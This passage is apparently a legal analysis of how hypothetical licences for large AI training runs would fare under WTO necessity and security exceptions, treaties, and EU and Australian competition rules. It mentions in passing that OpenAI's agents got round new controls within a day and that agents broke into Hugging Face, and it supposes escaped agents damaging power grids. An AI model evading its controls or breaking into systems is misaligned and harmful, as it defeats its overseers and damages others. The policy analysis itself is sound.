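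The government could also describe the licence as one part of a wider policy. Under the tyre ruling, governments may address a complex problem with several measures whose effects are hard to separate. Export controls on chips, rules on the sale of foreign models or a treaty with other countries could make relocation less attractive. The government would have to show that it was already carrying out such a policy, because planned measures don't reduce any risk now.

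### Laws that restrict less

The complainant can point to alternatives already in force. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report incidents.

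The July version of the FRONTIER Act went further and would have required the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended development. An emergency order would have lasted 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

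These laws differ most in whether an official can stop a run, which matters more to the comparison than the size of their fines.

| Alternative | Main safeguard | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Published plans and incident reports | No general power to require approval |
| Illinois law | The same, plus annual audits | No general power to require approval |
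| EU AI Act | Testing, security and risk reduction | No approval before training; regulators can restrict a model on the market |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Continuous checks by a verifier | Yes, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Version A | Safety criteria for every run | Yes, before the run starts |

If the government's chosen level of protection is that nobody starts a large run until an official has checked its security, the transparency laws do not achieve it. A published plan may be a bad one, and an annual audit may come months after a run has finished. The emergency power comes closer, but someone has to notice the danger before it can be used. In July OpenAI's agents got round its new controls within a day, which is less time than the verifier would have had to make its referral.

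These laws are therefore weak alternatives to a licensing requirement. They would be stronger if the government had accepted them for comparable dangers. If it let companies handle deadly viruses subject only to audits, the complainant would rely on the beef ruling and ask why AI needs prior approval. The comparison would help the government if it required a licence for that work too.

The companies have also proposed alternatives. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would require risk assessments before each new training run, outside testing, and independent assessors inside the company with the same access as employees. Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next flagship model's pretraining by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, but argued that only legislation would make all companies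 comply. That makes it hard for a complainant to argue that voluntary pauses could replace a law. Mandatory assessors would be a stronger alternative, particularly if they could halt a run, but a law giving them that power would be close to a licence with a different procedure.

Version A is the obvious alternative to Version B. The government already needs safety criteria to choose its five licence holders, so it can hardly argue that applying them to all twelve applicants is impossible. It would have to show that twelve qualified developers are more dangerous than five, and that only a cap could address the extra danger.

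If the regulator has enough inspectors for only five companies, the complainant will ask why it can't hire more and charge the developers for them. The Appellate Body would excuse the government if the cost were prohibitive, or if there were too few experts in the world. The government would have a much weaker excuse if parliament had chosen not to increase the regulator's budget.

The government's fear of a race between companies is harder for the complainant to answer, because the danger wouldn't show up in any one company's safety record. The complainant could propose a minimum testing period for everyone, which would remove the advantage of hurrying. The government would then need evidence that companies would evade it. It would also have to explain why five rivals wouldn't race, when about that many companies are already racing at the frontier.

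### A small chance of catastrophe, worked through

The government's last argument for a cap is that even careful developers create some risk, and the risks add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that each licensed developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is close to *n*/10,000 when *n* is small. Suppose also that stricter criteria could halve each developer's risk and that all twelve could afford to meet them.

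| Law | Developers training | Risk per developer per year | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% |
| Version A with stricter criteria | 12 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.06% |
| Version B | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Version D, while no run is allowed | 0 | none | 0% |

The facts are the same in every row, so the result depends on the level of protection the government has chosen. If the government accepts a risk of up to 0.2% a year, Version A is enough and the cap is unnecessary. If it accepts up to 0.1%, Version A is not enough but the stricter criteria are, so the cap is still unnecessary. If it accepts no more than 0.05%, neither uncapped law is enough and the cap passes this comparison.

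Even then, the government would have to justify limiting licences to five. Issuing ten under the stricter criteria would also bring the total to about 0.05%, while letting in five more companies. A complainant that raised this alternative would have a good chance of winning.

A government that claimed to accept no risk could justify Version D, because it is the only option in the table with zero risk. It couldn't justify Version B that way, because the five licence holders create a risk of 0.05%, and under Regan's rule an alternative only has to keep risk that low.

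The readings of "necessary" give different results here. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Moving from Version A to Version B cuts the yearly chance by 0.07 percentage points, which is worth $7 billion a year on average. If the cap costs $10 billion a year in lost trade, a judge who balances costs and benefits would strike it down. On Regan's reading, the $10 billion is irrelevant so long as no alternative reaches the chosen level of protection. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a balancing judge has no agreed figure to use instead of $10 trillion, which is a practical reason to expect a panel to follow Regan.

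Relocation can cancel or reverse the cap's safety benefit. If the seven refused companies train abroad at the same risk, and a catastrophe there would harm the licensing country equally, its citizens still face a risk of 0.12% a year. If laxer foreign rules raise the risk to 1 in 5,000 for each of those seven, the total rises to about 0.19%, so the cap has made citizens less safe. But if racing among twelve developers doubled each one's risk, the annual risk under Version A would be 0.24%, and the case for a cap would be much stronger.

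Nobody can measure these probabilities, so a real government wouldn't have such a table. The asbestos ruling lets it describe the risk without numbers, but it can't leave its level of protection too vague to test alternatives against. If it did, a panel would look for the level in its laws and conduct. The FRONTIER Act's July version defined acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". A country with that definition in its law would find it hard to tell a panel that it accepted no risk, because it would have chosen to weigh risks against benefits, even if WTO law did not require it to.

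Version C needs this defence only if its costs breach some other rule, such as the promise of equal treatment. The defence would then be weak if the cheaper shared data centre gave the same protection. Version A is the easiest to defend because it admits every developer that meets its criteria. The complainant would have to challenge particular criteria, perhaps by showing that one keeps out foreign developers without preventing any harm.

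### Why exemptions lose cases

A law that passes the necessity test can still fail under the chapeau, which bans arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries "where like conditions prevail". The chapeau concerns how the government applies the law, so the law's exemptions can make it fail.

This happened to the United States in the gambling case. The Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or over the internet, while foreign companies remained under the criminal ban. The United States argued that a civil statute could not repeal older criminal laws by implication, but the panel was not persuaded. The Appellate Body held only that the United States, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the ban still applied to American companies. It did not find that the Act exempted them.

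The American lawyers argued only that there was no discrimination. They did not argue, as a fallback, that any difference for horse racing was justified.

Antigua also complained that prosecutors pursued an Antiguan operator but not similar American firms, and this complaint failed. The panel had relied on five cases, which the Appellate Body thought were far too few without information about the total number of suppliers, the pattern of enforcement and the reasons for each decision. With twelve applicants, a panel could examine every licensing decision. If all five licences went to domestic companies, that would prove little without the regulator's reasons for refusing each foreign applicant, which might be strong evidence of discrimination.

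Brazil and the EU also lost over exemptions from their bans. Brazil exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, from its import ban on retreaded tyres after a tribunal of the bloc ruled against the ban. The Appellate Body held that this reason had nothing to do with reducing waste tyres. The EU exempted seal products from traditional Inuit hunts, which in practice helped hunters in Greenland far more than those in Canada. The Appellate Body criticised the exemption's loose wording and found that the EU had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use it. In both cases the judges asked whether the reason for the different treatment was related to the aim of the ban.

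A government that exempted military projects would have trouble answering that question. A contractor's training run of 10^27 operations is no safer when the customer is an army. If the contractors are all domestic, the exemption looks much like the one for horse racing. The government would do better to put military projects under an equally strict military inspector and show that the standards match. Otherwise, it would have to argue that defence needs justify the difference, and that argument belongs under the security exception.

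Version D's treatment of incumbents is harder to judge, because most of the existing models it leaves on sale may be domestic. If the law is meant to prevent accidents during training, leaving those models on sale makes sense, because their training is over. If it is meant to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, the existing models are as dangerous as new ones, and the government would struggle to justify leaving them on sale. Exempting established developers from the licence would be even harder to justify under either aim, since their next training run carries the same risks as a newcomer's.

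**Nationality rules** would probably fare worst. A rule that only citizens may control a licensed developer would exclude a careful Canadian company while admitting a careless domestic one. The government could argue that it can't check foreign companies' records, but a similar argument failed for the United States in the 1996 dispute over petrol standards. The United States had let domestic refiners rely on their own past data but held most foreign refiners to a general average, because it thought the foreign data too hard to verify. The Appellate Body faulted it for not exploring cooperation with the foreign refiners' governments.

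A rule meant to prevent theft of the model is more likely to be upheld if it looks at particular risks, such as whether a company's home government can force it to hand over its work. That could justify treating two foreign countries differently, because conditions in them differ. It would not justify admitting companies from a country merely because it had signed a trade deal. Brazil lost a WTO case partly because it had exempted its Mercosur partners from a ban on imported retreaded tyres.

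A government that loses on the chapeau doesn't necessarily have to give up the licence. If it lost over a military exemption, it could end the breach by requiring its contractors to apply for licences like everyone else. In the gambling case, as Irwin and Weiler explain, the United States had the unattractive choice of allowing all internet gambling or repealing the horse-racing law. It first claimed that it needed to do nothing, because the Appellate Body had found only a failure of proof, but a second panel rejected that in March 2007. The United States kept its gambling laws and announced that it would withdraw its promise to open the sector.

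## Routes that avoid the necessity test: national security, waivers and treaties

A government that expects to fail the necessity test can plead national security instead. Article XIV bis of GATS, which closely follows Article XXI of the GATT, protects any action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Article XIV bis has no chapeau, so a security measure may openly favour one country over another. If invoking the article were enough to settle the matter, a government could shield Version B from any challenge by calling it a security law.

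### What the security clause covers

In the texts that Weiler and colleagues reprint, the national security clause covers a services measure only if it relates to provisioning a "military establishment" or to nuclear materials, or if the government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATT list is nearly the same, but covers trade in arms and other military goods.

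The military item would help a government defend the exemption that is hard to justify under the chapeau. If it let army contractors train large models without a licence, it could argue that the exemption relates to provisioning its own forces. It might also use the item to refuse a licence to a developer that trains models for a hostile army. But most of the seven companies that Version B turns away want to sell to businesses and the public, so the item doesn't justify the cap. The nuclear item covers materials such as uranium, not models that could advise a bomb-maker. A licence for civilian developers therefore depends on the emergency item.

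Another paragraph lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, even when there is no emergency. A regulator could use it to keep a classified hacking test from a panel. The government would still have to prove the rest of its defence, but with less evidence. GATS also requires governments to inform the Council for Trade in Services as fully as possible about their security measures and when those measures end.

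### Who decides whether there is an emergency

The United States has long maintained that each state decides national security questions for itself. It calls them "political matters not susceptible for review" in a submission quoted in Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*.

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against Eastern Europe, and it warned that almost anything could count as "war potential". Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a Georgetown law journal article, recounts that the other governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. They never examined whether the licences discriminated. This was a vote among governments, many of them American allies, so it is weak evidence of how a panel should read the national security clause.

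No panel interpreted the clause until 2019. After relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. According to the panel's report (WTO, 2019), lorries and trains had to enter from Belarus with special seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods altogether. Russia hardly defended these rules on their merits, arguing instead that the panel lost jurisdiction as soon as Russia invoked the clause. The United States accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that there was no legal standard by which it could judge. China, which would later complain about American chip controls, thought the panel could review the case but urged "extreme caution".

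The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. It left the government wide discretion over whether the action was necessary, limited by good faith. Global Trade Relations' *Russia* reproduces the panel's statement that a government may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests. The measure must also be at least plausible as protection for the interest the government names. Russia met these conditions easily because the two countries were close to war.

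Later panels followed the same approach, and governments have lost on different points:

| Ruling | Measure | Emergency? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods in transit | Yes | Excused |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Obstacles to a Qatari broadcaster's use of Saudi courts | Yes | Excused |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Refusal to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes | Yes | Not excused, because it did not plausibly protect security |
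| United States, 2022 | Duties on steel and aluminium | No | Not excused |
| United States, 2022 | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | No | Not excused |

Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself against terrorism and extremism. The panel accepted that aim and understood why a government that had cut ties with Qatar might keep Qataris out of its courts. But it could not see how tolerating large-scale piracy, which also hurt companies from other countries, served that aim.

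In 2022 the American government argued that it needed a healthy steel industry for its armed forces and critical infrastructure. The panel did not reject the link between steel and security, as Jaffe points out, but it found that general worries about military supply do not amount to an emergency. In the Hong Kong case, the panel described an emergency as a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity", a breakdown or near-breakdown in international relations. It found that China's treatment of human rights in Hong Kong had not led to one.

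Of these reports, WTO members have adopted only the Russian one. The United States appealed its losses to the Appellate Body, which has no sitting members, and Qatar ended its case against Saudi Arabia while an appeal was pending. *Security exceptions under the GATS*, a commentary on the services clause, proposes that members agree on what "essential security interests" means, but the United States has little reason to negotiate about a question it claims the right to decide for itself.

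### An accident inside one's own company

Suppose the government adopts its licence because it fears that a domestic developer will lose control of a model during training, and no foreign government has threatened anyone. The 2019 panel counted keeping law and order at home among a state's essential security interests, so preventing an AI disaster would qualify. It would be harder for the government to show an emergency in international relations.

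The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state", according to the American Society of International Law. AI agents that shut down a country's hospitals would cause instability that engulfed it. But the treaty requires an emergency in *international relations*, which an accident in a domestic data centre might not affect.

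Timing is another problem, because the government must act "in time of" the emergency and Version B is a permanent law meant to prevent one. The pipeline ruling doesn't help. It let the EU act before anyone cut off its gas, but it concerned the public order exception.

Some governments have written broader clauses. ASEAN's *2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA Appendix Chapter 14* (2025), which amends the Southeast Asian bloc's agreement on trade in goods, lists "domestic emergency" alongside war. It also protects measures against deliberate attempts to disable communications, power or water systems. If a services agreement had the same wording, a government could halt all training while it dealt with an AI disaster at home. The infrastructure provision might not cover an accident, since even the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem not to have been trying to disable anything. WTO members have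 neither provision to rely on.

An AI danger could become an emergency under the WTO clause if it crossed a border. If escaped AI agents damaged another country's power grid and that country threatened to retaliate, a panel would probably find heightened tension or crisis. The Hong Kong panel declined to say that an emergency must involve military interests, so an unintended disaster could qualify.

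A government could instead point to the AI race between the United States and China. The 2019 panel held that "political or economic differences" are not enough by themselves, according to Allen & Overy's *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine*, so competition for the lead in AI would not count, though military tension over Taiwan might. *Separating the Political from the Economic* links the panel's light demands on Russia to the dispute's closeness to the "hard core" of armed conflict, and leaves open how the clause applies to disputes further from it.

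Even if the tension counted, the measure would have to make sense as a response to it. Refusing licences to Chinese developers would be a plausible reaction to a crisis with China, but capping licences at five for applicants of any nationality would be a strange one, because it would slow the country's own companies too. The security clause therefore gives more protection to a law that shuts out a rival's companies than to one that treats everyone alike. The safety argument favours the law that treats everyone alike, since a domestic developer's accident is just as dangerous.

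### The directive of June 2026

The American directive that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models illustrates how the clause would work for AI. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government because its Canadian teams lost access.

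If Canada had brought a WTO case and shown a breach, the United States could easily have named a security interest, since it feared cyberattacks. The link between that interest and the directive is weaker, because the directive was aimed only at foreigners, while American criminals could also use a way round a model's safeguards. The government could answer that hostile intelligence services are mostly foreign, which might satisfy a test that requires only plausibility.

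The United States would probably have failed to show an emergency in international relations, because a flaw in an American company's product is not a breakdown in relations with Canada. If it had relied on tension with China instead, it would have had to explain why it cut off Canadians, perhaps by arguing that access could leak through third countries.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, before consultations would have ended, so no panel could have ruled in time. A government can do a lot of damage to foreign customers with short security measures before WTO procedures have any effect.

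### China's complaint about chip controls

Export controls on AI chips matter to a licensing scheme because a government may rely on them to stop developers who are refused a licence from training abroad. The US controls have been in place since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. China asked for consultations at the WTO that December. Its main claims are that the United States treats exports to China worse than exports elsewhere and restricts exports in a way the GATT forbids. It also challenges the limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers under the WTO's rules on services.

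China says that the American control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 in internationally recognised arrangements, and that the United States' real aim is to preserve its technological lead. The United States agreed to talk but repeated its position that security is not for the WTO to review. China expanded the complaint in January 2025 to cover newer controls. According to Jaffe, the dispute has not gone to a panel.

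Jaffe calls the case surprisingly close. The controls seem on their face to breach the GATT, although hardly any precedent exists because governments have avoided the question. The American defence would depend on which item of the security clause it used. Jaffe thinks the emergency item is the hardest to use, given the two American defeats in 2022, and recommends the item on supplying a military establishment. The Hong Kong panel suggested that the military supply item involves a lighter test, since it describes a type of trade rather than a grave situation.

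No panel has applied the military item to goods with both civilian and military uses. Jaffe draws on a test proposed by the scholar Kentaro Ikeda, which considers how likely the goods are to reach an army, how sensitive they are and whether there is military tension. A chip built to military specifications would easily pass. More evidence would be needed for an ordinary commercial chip. Jaffe cites a Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban.

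That evidence shows that some chips reach the army, but not that the trade as a whole exists "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", since Chinese shops, banks and hospitals buy the same chips. If the item covered any product an army might acquire, it would extend to food and lorries, and the Czechoslovak delegate's warning about "war potential" would have been right. A panel would probably look for some limit, and the importance of advanced chips to modern weapons would help the United States more than the evidence of smuggling would.

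China could also cite recent American conduct. In November 2025 the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending its controls to companies half-owned by listed Chinese firms. In return, China eased its controls on critical minerals. A complainant could question whether a security measure is essential if the government will trade it for minerals. The United States could reply that minerals are a security interest too.

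An American win on the chip controls would do little to help defend Versions B, C or D, because those controls concern what a foreign army may obtain, while the licence mainly concerns what domestic and foreign companies might do by accident. Such a win would help a government that wanted to refuse a licence to a particular developer with military customers abroad.

### Agreements between governments

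A government that wants to restrict training with other countries' consent could join a treaty. No country has adopted one, but there are several drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban civilian and military AI systems above a fixed amount of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a similar agreement in November 2025. According to the institute's *Summary*, the agreement would begin with the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits as the institute's agreement and restricts the chip trade with countries outside the treaty.

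*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a looser system in which an international organisation would certify countries whose regulators enforce common standards, including licences for large training runs. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and might stop selling chips to those countries.

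| Proposal | Rule on training | Treatment of countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 operations, regulation from 10^21 | Suspected dangerous projects reported to the UN Security Council |
| MIRI | Ban above 10^24, monitoring above 10^22 | Sanctions, with cyber or military action as a last resort |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Ban above 10^24, reporting from 10^22 | Chip sales normally refused, and the same last resort |
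| Trager and colleagues | Licences above a threshold such as 10^24 | Import bans and limits on chip exports |

The bans start at a hundredth of the hypothetical law's threshold. MIRI notes that about 30 models had already passed 10^25 operations by 2025. Countries that joined would in effect adopt a much stricter Version D and have little reason to sue each other over it.

### Countries outside the treaty

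Countries that did not join would keep all their WTO rights, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. If the United States and China signed MIRI's agreement but Japan did not, and the United States then stopped a Japanese subsidiary from training a model, Japan could complain that this was a quota of zero. The United States could not use its agreement with China as a defense.

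WTO panels have refused to let a treaty change WTO rules when only some members have joined it. The EU defended its slow approval of genetically modified crops partly by citing a UN protocol on biosafety, which the United States had not joined. The panel held in 2006 that it didn't have to take into account a treaty that did not bind all WTO members. In 2015, in a dispute between Peru and Guatemala over farm duties, the Appellate Body held that two members that want to change their WTO obligations to each other must use the WTO's own procedures, such as amendments, waivers and the provisions for free trade areas.

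A treaty can still strengthen a defence under the general exceptions. The best precedent is an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats came from uncertified countries, and partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States then made the certification rules more flexible and kept negotiating. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, although the talks had not yet produced a treaty.

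Like the first shrimp ban, the plan to certify countries would shut out careful developers because of their governments' failings. Trager and colleagues could answer that nobody can tell from a finished model how safely it was trained, so a reliable regulator is the only evidence available. They also propose that the organisation monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, which would give poorer countries a realistic way to qualify. Letting companies in uncertified countries request the same monitoring would deal with most of the objection.

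The paper's legal appendix concludes that such restrictions would probably pass the necessity test if they work, because they would follow internationally agreed standards. This is reasonable if most countries take part. But the paper also suggests that the project could start with a small group, which would weaken the argument, since WTO rules give special weight only to standards from bodies that all members may join. The appendix also relies on the security exceptions, but doesn't discuss whether there would be an emergency.

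### Waivers and the Security Council

WTO members can also waive a rule for a particular purpose. They did this for conflict diamonds, which rebel groups were selling to pay for wars in Africa. Under the Kimberley Process, participating governments certify rough diamonds and refuse to trade them with countries outside the scheme. That discriminates against outsiders and blocks imports and exports, so in 2003 the members waived the relevant GATT rules, and they have since renewed the waiver.

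A waiver for an AI treaty would remove the need to prove necessity or an emergency. It would have to name each rule that the treaty's members expected to break. These would include the GATS rule on market access for a ban on training, and the GATT rules on discrimination and export restrictions for a ban on chip sales to countries outside the treaty. Under the agreement that set up the WTO, three quarters of WTO members can grant a waiver in exceptional circumstances. The waiver must have an end date, and members review it every year if it lasts more than one year.

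In practice WTO members look for consensus, so one determined opponent may be enough to stop a waiver. Few governments wanted to defend the trade in conflict diamonds, but many would object to losing access to AI chips. Those most likely to stay outside the treaty would have the strongest reason to block the waiver.

A UN Security Council resolution could bind these countries too. The security clauses in both treaties protect action a government takes "in pursuance of its obligations" under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. The Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions and gives those obligations priority over other treaties. In 2004 the Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws, including export controls, that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could in principle require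 states to control large training runs in the same way.

The protection would cover only what the Council required. A resolution requiring states to license large training runs would protect Version A, but not the cap in Version B, which would be the government's own choice and would need its own defence. A resolution imposing a worldwide pause would protect Version D. A resolution that only encouraged these measures would not protect them, because it would create no obligation. The right of self-defence, which the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft cites to justify acting against countries that build superintelligence, would not be enough either, because the Charter permits self-defence but doesn't require it. Reporting a suspected violator to the Council, as Miotti's draft requires, would change nothing in trade law until the Council acted. The United States and China can each veto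 a resolution, so any resolution would have to be acceptable to both.

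## How the EU, Australia, China and the United States test such restrictions internally

A developer refused a licence under Version B cannot sue at the WTO, and its own government may prefer not to. It may have more success under the licensing country's internal rules. The EU, Australia and China all test whether governments within their borders restrict competition more than necessary, and they do so more directly than any WTO agreement. The United States mostly leaves its states free to restrict competition and focuses on companies' conduct. These tests matter most when one part of a larger market acts alone, so this section assumes that Germany, Victoria, Guangdong province or California adopts the invented law.

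| System | What brings a law under the test | What the government has to show | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Any licence requirement for a service | A public interest that it pursues consistently, and no milder rule that works as well | Companies, in national courts |
| Australia | Any restriction on competition | Benefits greater than the costs, and no other way to reach the aim | Governments, among themselves |
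| China | Any limit on entry or fair competition | An accepted aim, the least harmful means and an end point | The market regulator and senior officials |
| United States | A burden on trade between states | Little, unless the law favours local companies | Companies, in court |

### Gambling licences in the EU

The EU treaties let a company based in one member state set up in the others and sell services there. These rights cover almost any paid service and don't depend on a list of commitments, so it doesn't matter whether training counts as data processing or research. An American or Chinese developer can use them through a subsidiary based in Ireland, for example, and the subsidiary can bring a case in a German court itself.

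The closest rulings concern gambling, which governments also tend to limit to a few operators because they think it dangerous. In *Placanica* (2007), an Italian betting case, the European Court of Justice held that forbidding companies to take bets without a licence is itself a restriction on these rights. Even Version A would therefore need a justification in the EU, although it passes the WTO's quota rule. The court left it to national courts to decide whether a limit on the number of operators genuinely served its aim.

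A cap can fail that test because of the government's other policies. In the European Court of Justice's *Carmen Media Group* (2010), a betting company licensed in Gibraltar wanted to offer sports bets online in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which reserved sports betting and most lotteries for a state-owned company. The state said it was protecting people from addiction. But between 2000 and 2006 the number of casinos in Germany grew from 66 to 81, and the authorities relaxed the rules on slot machines, the most addictive form of gambling, for instance by cutting the minimum length of a game from 12 seconds to 5.

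The judges said that a restriction must pursue its aim in a "consistent and systematic manner", and that a German court could reasonably conclude that this one did not. It made no difference that the state controlled betting while the federal government controlled slot machines, because the two had a joint duty to comply. The headline of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The public monopoly of the organisation of sporting bets and lotteries* (2010), states that the German monopoly was inconsistent, but the judgment left that finding to the German court.

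Germany could run into the same trouble with Version B if it caps developers at five because large runs are dangerous, while its economics ministry pays those five to train bigger models faster. The government would probably rely on the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Ladbrokes v Sporttotalisator* (2010), about an exclusive betting licence in the Netherlands. The court accepted that a state's limits on gambling can be consistent even if it lets the licence holder advertise and add new games, since a legal supplier may have to be attractive to draw customers away from illegal ones. Germany could argue that safe domestic models likewise have to be good enough to draw users away from riskier foreign ones. The argument would be more convincing if the subsidies paid for safety tests.

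The fixed compute threshold is another weak point. Different kinds of gambling may have different rules, and by the same reasoning Germany could regulate small models lightly if they were less dangerous. But Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained several of this year's leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a developer could ask why Germany caps some dangerous runs and ignores others. In the 2016 Admiral Casinos case, which CMS's *ECJ rulings attempt to strike balance in EU gambling sector* calls a more nuanced reading of the consistency test, the court held that judges should also consider how a restriction has worked since the legislature passed it. A threshold that made sense at first might therefore fail a later challenge.

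Version D and any law whose only criterion is that the regulator be "satisfied" face a further obstacle. Under Schleswig-Holstein's rules, nobody had an established right to a licence, but the court in Carmen Media held that a licensing system still needs objective, non-discriminatory criteria that applicants know in advance, and an effective remedy in court. A regulator that could not say what evidence would end the pause would probably fail this test.

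The gambling cases may make Germany's chances look better than they are, however. The court gives governments a lot of freedom over gambling because moral views differ between countries and the EU has no common gambling law, but the EU does have a common AI law. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. But the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts points out that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. Germany would argue that this is a gap member states may fill, while a refused developer would argue that the Act deliberately leaves research free. The preamble better supports the developer's argument, so Germany might lose before any court considered whether the restriction was necessary.

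Version B would be easier to defend if the EU adopted it itself, because the court normally asks only whether the EU's own legislation on complex technical matters is manifestly inappropriate for its aim.

### Capped licences under the Services Directive

The EU's Services Directive of 2006 turns many of these principles into detailed rules for licences. It excludes gambling but not AI, although a more specific EU law prevails where the two conflict. In 2018 the court held that the directive's rules on setting up a business apply even in purely domestic cases. A German developer refused a licence in Germany could therefore invoke them, whereas GATS gives domestic companies no such protection.

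Under the directive, a government may require a licence only if the requirement doesn't discriminate, serves an overriding public interest and can't be replaced by a milder rule. The directive's example of an inadequate milder rule is an inspection after the event that would come too late to be effective. That reasoning supports a training licence meant to prevent theft or escape, since nobody can recall a stolen model. It gives much less support to a licence meant to prevent misuse, because officials could inspect the finished model before its release.

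Governments must justify a cap on the number of licences as necessary and proportionate. Stricter rules apply if the cap exists because natural resources or technical capacity are scarce. The government must then choose licence holders through an open and impartial procedure, for a limited period, without automatic renewal or any advantage for existing holders. Italy's repeated extension of beach and lakeside concessions without a competition was found to breach these rules in 2016. If Germany capped large runs because its power grid could support only five, the holders would probably have to compete again when their licences expired. It is less clear whether a shortage of safety inspectors counts as a lack of technical capacity.

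The directive forbids some licensing conditions however good the government's reasons. A regulator may not make a licence depend on economic demand for another supplier, and it may not let an applicant's competitors take part in the decision, even as advisers. The directive also treats an official's silence after the deadline as approval, unless the public interest justifies a different rule. (The WTO's 2021 disciplines let a regulator announce that silence means refusal.) Safety would surely justify a different rule for AI training licences, but Germany would have to write it into the law.

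Version C is harder to defend under the directive than under the WTO's quota rule. The fifth applicant could argue that requiring a private data centre is disproportionate when a cheaper shared one gives the same protection. It could also object to paying for checks it had already passed in France, because a government may not duplicate another member state's equivalent controls.

### Exclusive rights and state-backed cartels

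Article 106 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts what governments may do for companies that hold special or exclusive rights. A government violates the article if it puts such a company in a position where it can hardly avoid abusing its market power. In 1991 the European Court of Justice applied this rule to the legal monopoly of a German job agency, which covered executive recruitment even though the agency was plainly unable to provide that service.

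The article fits Version B poorly, because five rival developers are not a dominant company. It would apply more easily if the law gave existing licence holders power over newcomers. In Greece, nobody could hold a motorcycle race without the consent of a motoring club that organised races itself. The court held in 2008 that EU law did not allow the club to have this power without limits and review. If Germany required the consent of the first five developers before licensing a sixth, the result would probably be the same.

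EU law also limits how far a state may help companies to collude. In Van Eycke, a 1988 case about Belgian savings accounts, the court said that a member state breaks its duty to keep the competition rules effective if it requires or encourages an agreement that those rules forbid, reinforces the effects of one, or hands companies the job of regulating their own market.

The court went further in a 2003 case about CIF, a consortium of Italian match manufacturers. Italian law had made the manufacturers join the consortium, which shared out production among them. The court held that a national competition authority must set aside such a law. The authority could not fine the companies for past conduct that the law had required, but it could fine them if they continued it after the authority's decision became final.

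Version B is not a cartel on its own, but it would raise a competition problem if the developers negotiated a limit on the pace of training and Germany then wrote it into their licences. EU competition law expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", and a negotiated slowdown is such an agreement. Huijts thinks companies can probably hold carefully structured talks on common safety standards, provided these don't obstruct newcomers. Germany could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, based on its own evidence and after consulting everyone affected.

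The companies might also rely on Wouters, a 2002 case in which the court allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But in 2023 the court limited that reasoning to agreements whose object isn't to restrict competition. A joint cap on progress might well have that object, even if its motive was safety.

### Australia's two-part test

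Under clause 5(1) of the Competition Principles Agreement, which Australia's federal, state and territory governments made in 1995, a law should not restrict competition unless the government can demonstrate that the restriction's benefits to the community as a whole outweigh its costs, and that the law's objectives can only be achieved by restricting competition.

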